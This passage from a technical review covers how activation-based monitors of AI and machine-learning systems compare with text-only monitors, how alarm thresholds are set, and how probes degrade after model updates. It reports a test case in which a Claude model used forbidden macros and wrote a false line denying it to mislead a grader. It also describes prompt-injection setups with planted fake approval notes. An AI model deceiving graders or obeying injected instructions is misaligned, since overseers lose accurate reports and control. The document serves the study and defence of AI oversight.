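Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and on two similar ones, yet its AUROC on the characters' statements was 0.171. Something else in those conversations must have distorted its scores, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

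## Whether internal access tells a monitor more than inputs and outputs do

Some of what a probe detects in a model's activations is also visible in the text. For example, the deception probes that responded to an instruction to play a character detected something anyone could have read. Before crediting a monitor's success to internal access, a developer has to know how well a monitor would do with only the inputs and outputs.

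### Why look inside

Outputs can mislead a monitor. In the test of *TRIM*, a baseline that used the network's confidence did worse than guessing. A language model's text can also omit what drove an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The task forbade macros, a shorthand for repeated commands. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but a program that translates activations into text described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

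Internal access can also give an earlier warning. The activations for a prompt exist before the model writes its first word, so a monitor that uses them could stop a bad answer before anyone reads it.

### What activations can add in principle

Suppose a monitor can see a network's whole input, x. Because the weights are fixed, the activations h are a fixed function of that input, h = f(x). Any score g(h) that a monitor computes from the activations equals g(f(x)), which is a score computed from the input. An observer with unlimited computing power and unlimited labelled examples could therefore match any activation monitor by using the input alone. If Y is the fact to be detected, such as whether the answer is wrong, then

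I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x) and I(Y; x, h) = I(Y; x)

where I(Y; x) is the average amount by which knowing x reduces uncertainty about Y. Activations may even hold less than the input. A unit with weights of −1 and 2 and a constant of −0.5 outputs zero for pixels of 0.9 and 0.2 and also for pixels of 0.8 and 0.1, so its activation can't distinguish them. The argument also covers language models that pick their words partly at random, provided that the observer sees the words picked so far.

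Real monitors can do only limited computation, so they can gain a lot from calculations the network has already done. Suppose a detector fails whenever exactly one of two things is true: the scene is dark (x₁ = 1) or the camera is in night mode (x₂ = 1). A linear monitor that reads only x₁ and x₂ gets at most three of the four combinations right. Now suppose the network has a unit with the activation a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both are true. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2a is 1 in the two failing cases and 0 in the others, so a linear monitor that also reads a gets all four right. The activation adds no information beyond x₁ and x₂, but it supplies a nonlinear calculation that the monitor can't do itself.

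In practice, internal access may make a simple monitor more accurate, or reduce the number of labelled examples or the computation it needs. A monitor without that access can match the accuracy if it is bigger or has more data. The saving in computation is harder to match, because a probe may need only a millionth of the operations of a separate monitoring model.

The argument fails when the observer lacks something that helps determine the activations. A company that screens only users' messages doesn't see the instructions a business placed before the conversation, but the activations may reflect them. A memory fault changes the activations without changing the input. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model has a similar problem, because the weights may contain a secret that appears nowhere in the text.

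In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) deliberately put information into a model's activations that was absent from the text. While the language model Qwen3-14B processed a question, they added a random vector to its activations, with a positive or negative sign chosen at random. A monitor with access to the model's internal states learned to identify the sign.

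### The original run and a second reading

Oldfield and colleagues tested in their main experiments whether a monitor needs the computation that produced an answer, or works just as well when the same model processes the conversation again in a different form.

The first task concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's opinion. The models judged whether forum posters had behaved badly, answering A or B with no written reasoning. Each model answered once without a hint and once with the user's opinion in the prompt. Oldfield and colleagues kept only the cases where the second answer agreed with the user. The monitor saw the run with the hint and had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without it. The text alone can't show this, because a model that agrees with the user might have given the same answer without the hint.

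The monitor is a small set of extra weights that take effect only after the conversation has ended. Until then the model runs as usual, and the monitor can draw on what the layers have stored for every token. Oldfield and colleagues compared the original run with three altered versions:

- **Paraphrased:** another language model rewords the post.
- **Serialised:** the wording stays the same, but the whole exchange appears inside one user message, with tags to show who wrote what.
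- **System-prompted:** the wording and the turns stay the same, but an opening instruction explains that this is a replay.

They trained and tested a separate monitor on each version, always with the labels from the original run. The table shows the average AUROC over five training runs.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
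| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run gave the best average on every model, but its lead over the strongest altered version was only 0.004 to 0.014. With a lead of 0.014, the monitor correctly ranks about 140 more out of every 10,000 pairs of one changed and one unchanged answer. For Gemma-4-12B, the lead is within the margin of error.

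The answer margin compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. If the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.55, the hint may well have decided the answer, whereas at 0.98 it probably made no difference. This score needs no training and no access to hidden layers, yet on Qwen3-32B it came within 0.013 of the best monitor.

All four trained monitors use activations, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a text-only monitor would perform. It does show that monitors keep most of their performance when the activations come from a second reading of the conversation. Using activations from the original run still saves the computation of that second reading.

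The second task was about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model will process. When the model reviewed a proposed software change, a planted note stated that a human had already approved it and that the model should accept it. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. Oldfield and colleagues report only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything. On Qwen3-14B, the original run scored 0.94, the best altered version 0.93 and the answer margin only 0.56. On Gemma-4-12B, the scores were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.82, so the answer margin scored highest, though the difference was within the margin of error. A simple baseline can therefore be nearly useless on one model and score highest on another, even for the same task.

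The original run helped more where rewording changed the model's behaviour. In about one in six of the sycophancy test cases for Qwen3-14B, paraphrasing the post changed the model's answer without a hint. All the monitors did worse on such cases. The AUROC of the answer margin was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor with the original run still had the highest average on all four models, often with a larger lead than before. The models may be nearly undecided in these cases, so small details of the original computation matter more. A developer who expects users to phrase the same request in many ways should report such cases separately, because they are too few to change the overall average much.

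Oldfield and colleagues also tested forecasting. They trained monitors on Qwen3-14B runs without a hint to predict whether a given hint would change the answer, and the monitor with access to the original computation again did best.

### Output confidence against probes

For detecting factual errors, it can be hard to improve on a model's confidence in its own answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 quiz questions to seven fairly small models and trained linear probes to separate right answers from wrong ones, using activations from just before the answer or from its first few tokens. They compared the probes with a confidence score, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, adjusted for length.

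| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probes on all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though the comparison favours the probes by using the score from the best layer and position for each. The largest gap is 0.157 in the abstract but 0.101 in the results for individual models.

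Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added multiples of it just before the answer began. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, and no wrong answer became right. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a single change at one layer may be too crude. Steering also can't make a model state a fact it never learned. The failure rules out this method of correction in the models tested, but a probe can still be useful for flagging likely errors.

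Roy and colleagues see timing as the advantage of probes, because a probe can work before the first token, while their confidence score needs the answer. The evidence for a useful early signal is weak. On Pythia-1.4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.663 just before the answer and 0.580 four tokens later, and on Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.630 and 0.601. Neither difference is significant after correction for testing seven models. Roy and colleagues write that the Pythia-1.4B difference is, but its p-value is 0.012 and the correction requires one below about 0.007. The computation that produces those early activations also produces the probabilities for the first token, which Roy and colleagues did not test as an early warning. A developer who wants an early warning should test those probabilities.

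### Translating activations into words

A probe answers a single question that an engineer chose in advance, whereas newer methods describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that it receives as input. A natural-language autoencoder, the method behind the macro example, needs no questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a short text z, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector R(z). Training reduces the average of

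‖h − R(z)‖²

so a text that leaves out important features of the activations does badly. To measure success, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues divide this error by the error from always guessing the average vector, and subtract the result from 1. If the two errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the result is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training does not require the text to be true. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. In their models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased as the texts became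 more useful, and proposed a different training objective to limit them.

The method has helped in real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the verbaliser's texts well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. In a separate test, an automated auditor given such texts was better than the baselines at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved.

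These successes don't show how much of the information was available without the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the tests they used to track training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared access to activations with access to the input text for two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Both methods feed activations from one model into a second, which then answers questions such as which currency a country uses. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, LIT averaged 64% correct over six kinds of fact and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when it read the text instead. Li and colleagues then trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations. Answers based on the rebuilt text were at least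 as accurate as LIT's on four of the six kinds, so LIT may have done little more than recover the text.

For a stricter test, they trained a model on facts about invented people, which the describing model could learn only from that model's activations. Both methods scored zero. They also tried the reverse, training the describing model on the invented facts and taking activations from a model that had never seen them. The describing model still gave the invented facts in 12% to 50% of cases. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the describing model was evidently using its own knowledge.

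Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30. They collected 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change Gemma's behaviour and asked other language models to judge each claim from the transcript. Some judges could also use a tool that reads Gemma's activations, up to five times per claim. The table gives the judges' AUROC.

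| Judge | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any judge's performance, and two tools clearly worsened Gemini's. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely linked them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the cause in only three of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Its texts could also mislead a judge. In one case, Gemma filled in a streamer's name, "xqc", that it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's texts were about famous streamers, so the judge wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

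Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen did, and the reverse experiment gave the same result.

The same kinds of tools had helped auditors with models that researchers had trained to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the evidence is. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, a description of its activations may include that word even though it never appears in the conversation. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by some feature of the prompt, which the judge can already see. This fits the information argument, because only the secret-word case involves a cause of the behaviour that the judge cannot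 see.

The direct comparison most favourable to internal access is in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, Qwen did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. Its activations therefore held information that it couldn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was also in the text, and Qwen wasn't capable enough to extract it.

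### The comparison a developer has to run

To claim that internal access improves a monitor, a developer has to compare two monitors that differ only in that access. One uses the whole input, the whole output and the probabilities of the output's tokens, and the other uses the activations as well. She should train both on the same labelled examples with equal effort, then compare the share of errors each one catches on fresh cases at the false-alarm rate the application can tolerate. She should repeat the training several times, because gains as small as those in Oldfield and colleagues' work can disappear from one run to the next.

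The result will depend heavily on which model reads the text. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiment, a developer who used Qwen3-8B would conclude that activations help, while one who used Opus 4.8 might find that they add little. Activations can still be worth using if the stronger reader costs too much to run on every conversation, but the developer is then making a claim about cost and should report what each monitor costs at equal error rates. The case for the Gemini probes also rests on cost, since they came close to much larger monitors without beating them. A developer who claims that activations give early warning should compare them with a baseline that decides at the same moment, using the prompt and the first token's probabilities.

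To test whether a tool that describes activations adds information, the same auditor should work once from the transcript alone and once with the tool as well. Karvonen and colleagues note in their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that most case studies in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, lack this comparison. They would treat causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence, and ideally confirm them by changing the prompt or the activations.

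Sometimes nobody can check whether a tool that reads a model's internals is right, for instance about whether the model privately recognised a test as a test. A developer can then train a known secret into a copy of the model and see whether the tool finds it when a reader of the transcript can't. Success would show that the tool can detect something absent from the transcript. But a planted secret tends to stand out in the activations, so the tool may still miss a motive that arose in ordinary training.

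## From a score to a dependable alarm

An alarm policy turns a monitor's score into a decision that a car or chatbot can act on. It specifies how to combine scores, the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm, and what the system does next. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) examined probes for language models in four settings. The best AUROC in each setting was between 0.87 and 0.96, but none of the probes met Gao's conditions for a dependable alarm policy.

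### What AUROC leaves out

The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. Suppose every bad case scores higher than 92% of the good cases but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of good cases, they have to set the threshold above all the bad cases, and the monitor catches none of them. If they can tolerate 10%, they can set the threshold low enough to catch them all.

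A monitor can become more useful even as its AUROC falls. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, optimizing it for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. However, a similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced the share caught from 72% to 57%.

### Counting false alarms per task

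A language-model agent may call several tools and retry after a failure, and a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If the false-alarm rate is p per check, and a harmless task contains n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a rate of 5% and ten checks, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. With twenty checks it is 64.2%.

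Real checks are rarely independent. If each task has ten checks and 5% of checks raise a false alarm, the share of tasks with a false alarm can be anywhere from 5%, when the false alarms cluster in the same few tasks, to 50%, when no task has more than one. The developer can't tell from the rate per check where in this range the monitor lies, and collecting more checks from the same tasks won't help, so she has to count how many whole tasks have a false alarm.

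A car has the same problem on a larger scale. At two frames per second, an hour's drive contains 7,200 frames. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per frame would give a 51% chance of at least one false alarm per hour if the frames were independent. For systems that evolve partly at random, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) limits false alarms over all sampling times together, as a driver would want.

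### Why a 5% limit needs 59 good cases

To set a threshold, a developer runs the finished monitor on good tasks that were not used in its training and records the highest score in each. The simplest cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest of these scores, so a new task raises an alarm only if one of its scores exceeds them all.

Suppose she wants false alarms on at most 5% of good tasks. Her threshold is too low only if none of her m tasks came from the 5% of good tasks with the highest scores. Each task has a 95% chance of missing that group, so all m miss it with a probability of 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident in the threshold, she needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

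0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

She therefore needs at least 59 good tasks. A 10% limit needs 29, and a 1% limit needs 299.

With so few tasks, the threshold will usually be stricter than necessary, which means fewer detections. On average, a new good task scores higher than all 59 only 1.7% of the time. With 93 tasks, she can use the second-highest score as the threshold and still have the same confidence in the 5% limit.

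The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that later tasks come from the same population, so ten attempts at one task count as a single case. It does not estimate how many bad cases the monitor will catch, which depends on how far their scores exceed those of the good cases.

### Four probes under a fixed threshold

Gao applied this method in four settings. The first uses the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, and the second involves predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. The third uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing a planted instruction. The monitor reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B just after the model receives this text and predicts whether the model will follow the instruction. The fourth involves tasks in a web browser. Gao set each threshold for a limit of 5% or 10% and kept it fixed for the test.

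| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Actual false alarms | Caught at 10% setting | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
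| Browser tasks, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

The probe that averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 on AgentDojo, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the model carried out the planted instruction. These results are not quite comparable, because the AUROC is calculated on single attempts and each of the 38 cases covers up to ten attempts. The last-token probe, whose AUROC is calculated per case, detected two of the 38.

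At the 10% setting, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the test cases had come from the same population as the 100 used to set the threshold, the probability of this many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The model and the threshold had not changed, so the two sets of cases must have differed in some way that affected the probe's scores.

For the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent good cases, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms, so the policy set no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

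An overall rate can also hide large differences between types of task. On AgentDojo, all the correct alarms at the 5% setting came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. A comparison monitor that used only the text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on the Slack tasks.

### Three levels of claim

Gao distinguishes three claims a developer might make about a probe. The weakest, "representation accessibility", means that a probe can rank new cases using the activations. "Restricted predictive value" means that adding activations improves on a capable monitor given the same text at the same moment. "Alarm-policy validity" also requires a threshold fixed on independent cases, a false-alarm rate that stays within its limit during testing, enough bad cases to measure detection, and a statement of the burden alarms impose.

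The probes for high-stakes requests and refusals reached the middle level. At the 5% setting, adding activations to the text raised the share of high-stakes requests caught from 38% to 64% with little computation. The other two settings reached only the lowest level. On AgentDojo, adding the last-token activations to the text-based monitor didn't help, and at the 10% setting the two versions made identical decisions on the bad cases.

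None of the four reached the highest level, partly because Gao required a monitor to catch at least 80% of bad cases at both settings. Gao set that threshold in advance, but it isn't a universal standard. A company with no other monitor might be glad to catch 64%.

The samples are also small. Gao set a minimum of 40 bad cases for AgentDojo but had only 38, and so labels the result insufficient. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Both AgentDojo and the browser tasks used one layer of one model, and AgentDojo covered one type of attack. Gao analysed the first two settings after earlier results were known. Grouping ten attempts into one case made the AgentDojo test a stress test, and the results varied widely when Gao counted single attempts instead. Gao shows that a score with a high AUROC can still produce a useless alarm, but doesn't measure how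 often this happens.

### What an alarm gains and costs

A policy can satisfy all these conditions and still do no good if the response to an alarm is a poor one. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, defined three measures that compare the whole system with and without its monitor. Let S be the system's average safety score over a set of situations, and M its average score for getting its job done:

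Safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

Residual hazard = S(with a perfect network) − S(with monitor)

Availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The safety gain is the part of the unmonitored network's hazard that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is the part that remains.

The simplest version counts every frame equally and assumes that an alarm always averts the danger. The *TRIM* test had 6,019 frames, with 607 correct alarms, 311 missed errors and 1,887 false alarms. The monitor therefore averts danger in about 10% of frames (a safety gain of 0.10), misses it in about 5% (a residual hazard of 0.05) and interrupts the car needlessly in about 31% (an availability cost of 0.31).

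Frame-by-frame measurement can be far too optimistic about a moving vehicle. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an automatic brake and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checked image contrast and the consistency of the detector's boxes, and stopped the car when it found a problem. Over 53 runs, its frame-by-frame scores were good, with a safety gain of 0.19, a residual hazard of 0.06 and an availability cost of 0.07. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80%. A stop ended the run, so a false alarm early in the 220 frames made the car unavailable for all the remaining ones. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose less availability.

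A false alarm can also make the system less safe. In another of their tests, a drone has to make an emergency landing in a city, and a monitor checks each landing zone that the network proposes. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when each zone was assessed separately, but only about a third when the assessment was based on where the drone would actually come down, because it sometimes rejected the only safe zone.

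If the benefit of correct alarms and the harm of false ones are measured in the same unit, an operator can calculate the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting. Suppose 10 of 100 robot runs fail, stopping a failing run early saves 0.2 units of time, and stopping a good run wastes 1 unit. Catching every failure saves 2 units. False alarms on a share f of the 90 good runs waste 90f units, so the monitor is worth using only if f is below 2.2%.

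Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did a fuller version of this calculation for simulated robot arms that start again after an alarm. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%. This limit is low because a failure in their tests only wasted time. If a failure could injure someone, each correct alarm would be worth much more, and the operator could accept more false ones.

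### Acting in time

An alarm is useful only if the system can detect the problem and finish its response before any harm occurs:

detection time + fallback time < time from error to harm

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) studies devices that dose insulin automatically and measures the time between the alert and the hazard. Any countermeasure must be complete within that time.

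In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a detector that runs at ten frames per second and keeps missing an object until a monitor detects the error and the car brakes. Suppose the object is a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the monitor needs four frames to raise an alarm, the car covers 5.6 metres before braking. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 13.8 metres, so the car stops after about 19 metres. If the monitor takes one more second to confirm the error, the car needs 33 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. Requiring more frames before an alarm may reduce false alarms, but it leaves less room to brake.

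The fallback matters as much as the alarm. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 69 metres before she touches the brake. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing over control is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. They want more research on fallbacks, because a simple backup controller is hard to build for a vehicle that can't perceive the road without a neural network.

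A milder response is to switch to a backup sensor or examine part of the scene at higher resolution. If the system can't tell a car from a truck, it can treat the object as a "vehicle". A developer can also make the response depend on the situation, since a missed object is dangerous only at certain speeds and distances.

Whether an alarm comes in time also depends on the available responses. In a group of 66 failed robot runs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for moments when the robot still had at least an even chance of success. If the robot could only carry on, they found such a moment in 14 runs. If it could also pause, let go of the object and back away before trying again, they found such a moment in 34 runs. In the other 32, an alarm at any of the moments they tested would have been too late for either response, although the operator could still have restarted the task.

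The monitor may respond too late. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a design that then blocks high-risk actions and sends them for urgent review (failing closed), but allows lower-risk actions while logging and escalating them (failing open). After repeated timeouts, the whole system switches to a restricted mode. This is safer than the circuit breaker in Khatri's library, which responds to repeated failures by removing the probe's time limit.

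### When the network and its monitor fail together

A monitor that reads a network's activations depends on the same camera and early layers as the network. As with Schwalbe's rule about eyes, darkness can therefore make the detector and its monitor fail together, so the alarm may not sound when it is needed.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests three monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. One used other sensors to check that the aircraft was within the permitted approach path. Another compared the image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of visual complexity) with those of the training images. The third drew boxes around the detector's internal values, so it depended on the detector.

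On clean images, each monitor caught between 20% and 23% of the detector's errors, and all three together caught 48%. They complemented each other almost as well as independent monitors, which would have caught 51%. But combining them also added false alarms. The internal monitor alone rejected 8% of the good images, while the three together rejected 39%, which is too many for a safety-critical system, according to the paper.

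On images with strong artificial noise, the detector was wrong 82% of the time, and the internal monitor caught only 6% of its errors. The detector probably found no runway in many of these images, which would have left the monitor with no values to check. The paper concludes that internal monitors are weak on corrupted images in general, but its figures support this mainly for noise. With fog, blur or excessive brightness, the internal monitor caught 16% to 34% of errors. At the strongest noise level, the monitor of image properties caught every error simply by rejecting every image.

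Guerin and colleagues found a similar pattern with brightened photographs. A monitor based on the classifier's own features rejected about 23% of the images the classifier got wrong and 23% of those it got right, no better than choosing at random. A monitor based on a separate network, trained to compress and rebuild images, rejected 57% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones, which was better but still a poor way to detect errors. Ferreira and colleagues call a monitor's independence from the network a double-edged sword, because a monitor that uses no information from the network has difficulty predicting where that network is weak.

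Using different kinds of monitor therefore helps, but an engineer can't simply multiply their failure rates to find how often they fail together. Suppose a detector and a separate monitor each fail in one scene out of 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one scene out of 10,000. But if one scene in 200 is dark enough to make both fail, they fail together at least 50 times as often.

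In software engineering experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) recounts. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites similar results for groups of language models, where a vote can amplify a misconception that the models share. Different designs don't help if they all rely on the same bad evidence, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues about AI agents that share a corrupted source. The same forged document could mislead both a probe and a second language model.

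*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends judging diversity separately for each way a system can fail. For a pedestrian detector, a laser scanner adds protection against failures in the dark, while a second camera-based network may add little. If the scanner and the camera share a power supply, a single electrical fault can still disable both. Engineers should therefore test the network and its monitors together under each condition and count how often they all fail at once.

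### When an update makes a probe stale

Even a well-tested monitor can stop working when the developer updates the network. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and updated the models in twelve ways. Some updates were forms of quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights that the developer can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a model that is already quantised.

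Duan measured 2,520 combinations of model, update, layer, training run and monitored property:

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Drop of at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
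| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and in these tests it left the activations similar enough for the old probes to work. Merging the extra weights from fine-tuning into the model made almost no difference, so the damage came from the training and not from how the software applied those weights.

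The effect also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of combinations, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes for high-stakes requests in 21%. Probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them lost that much in only 8%, even though some of the fine-tuning was meant to change how the model refuses. The personal-information probes may have degraded more because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove such information from text.

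Performance at the threshold can get much worse even when AUROC barely changes. For the high-stakes probes, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same, but far more good cases may cross a fixed threshold. Developers therefore have to check the threshold as well as the ranking, even after quantisation.

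In most cases the information was still in the activations, but it had moved. New probes that Duan trained on a sample of the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair takes less work because it needs no new labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, records both sets of activations, and fits a map that converts the new activations into the old ones. The original probe can then be applied, unchanged, to the converted activations.

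In a targeted test of 216 combinations, this method repaired all 111 that needed it. Duan's criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the detailed results were much better than the criterion required. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The developer still needs known good cases to reset the threshold, and labelled bad ones to confirm that the repair worked.

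Duan tested only two fairly small models, and the 2,520 combinations are far from independent because many share a model, an update and test data. The large difference between quantisation and fine-tuning appeared in both models, but the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

### What should trigger a new test

Any fine-tuning of the network should trigger a full test of its monitors and a new threshold. If there are too many monitors to test at once, the developer can start with those most at risk. Duan trained a program to predict the drops in monitor performance from information available before the update, and it found the worst cases much faster than a simple table of past averages. Its predictions can set the order of testing but can't replace the tests. After quantisation, a quick check of the ranking and the threshold may be enough. The monitors also need a check after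 a change in the server software, because a hook may start copying a different vector.

A monitor can become less reliable when its surroundings change, even if the network stays the same. The excess false alarms on AgentDojo arose without any update to the network, and driving monitors did much worse when researchers moved them to a new dataset. A new camera, city, tool or set of user instructions is therefore a reason to test again. A slower fallback is another reason, because it leaves the monitor less time to raise an alarm.

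Some changes come without notice, so the operator should also track the alarm rate. As with the digit monitor, a sudden rise suggests that conditions have changed. A fall is harder to interpret, because the network may be making fewer errors or the monitor may have stopped detecting them.

Only cases with known answers can distinguish the two. Ferreira and colleagues recommend periodically evaluating a system on recorded data that people label afterwards. The operator should include cases that raised no alarm, since reviewing only the alarms will never reveal errors the monitor missed. She can also replay a fixed set of known failures after every change and count how many the monitor still catches.

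## How introspective evidence enters a safety case

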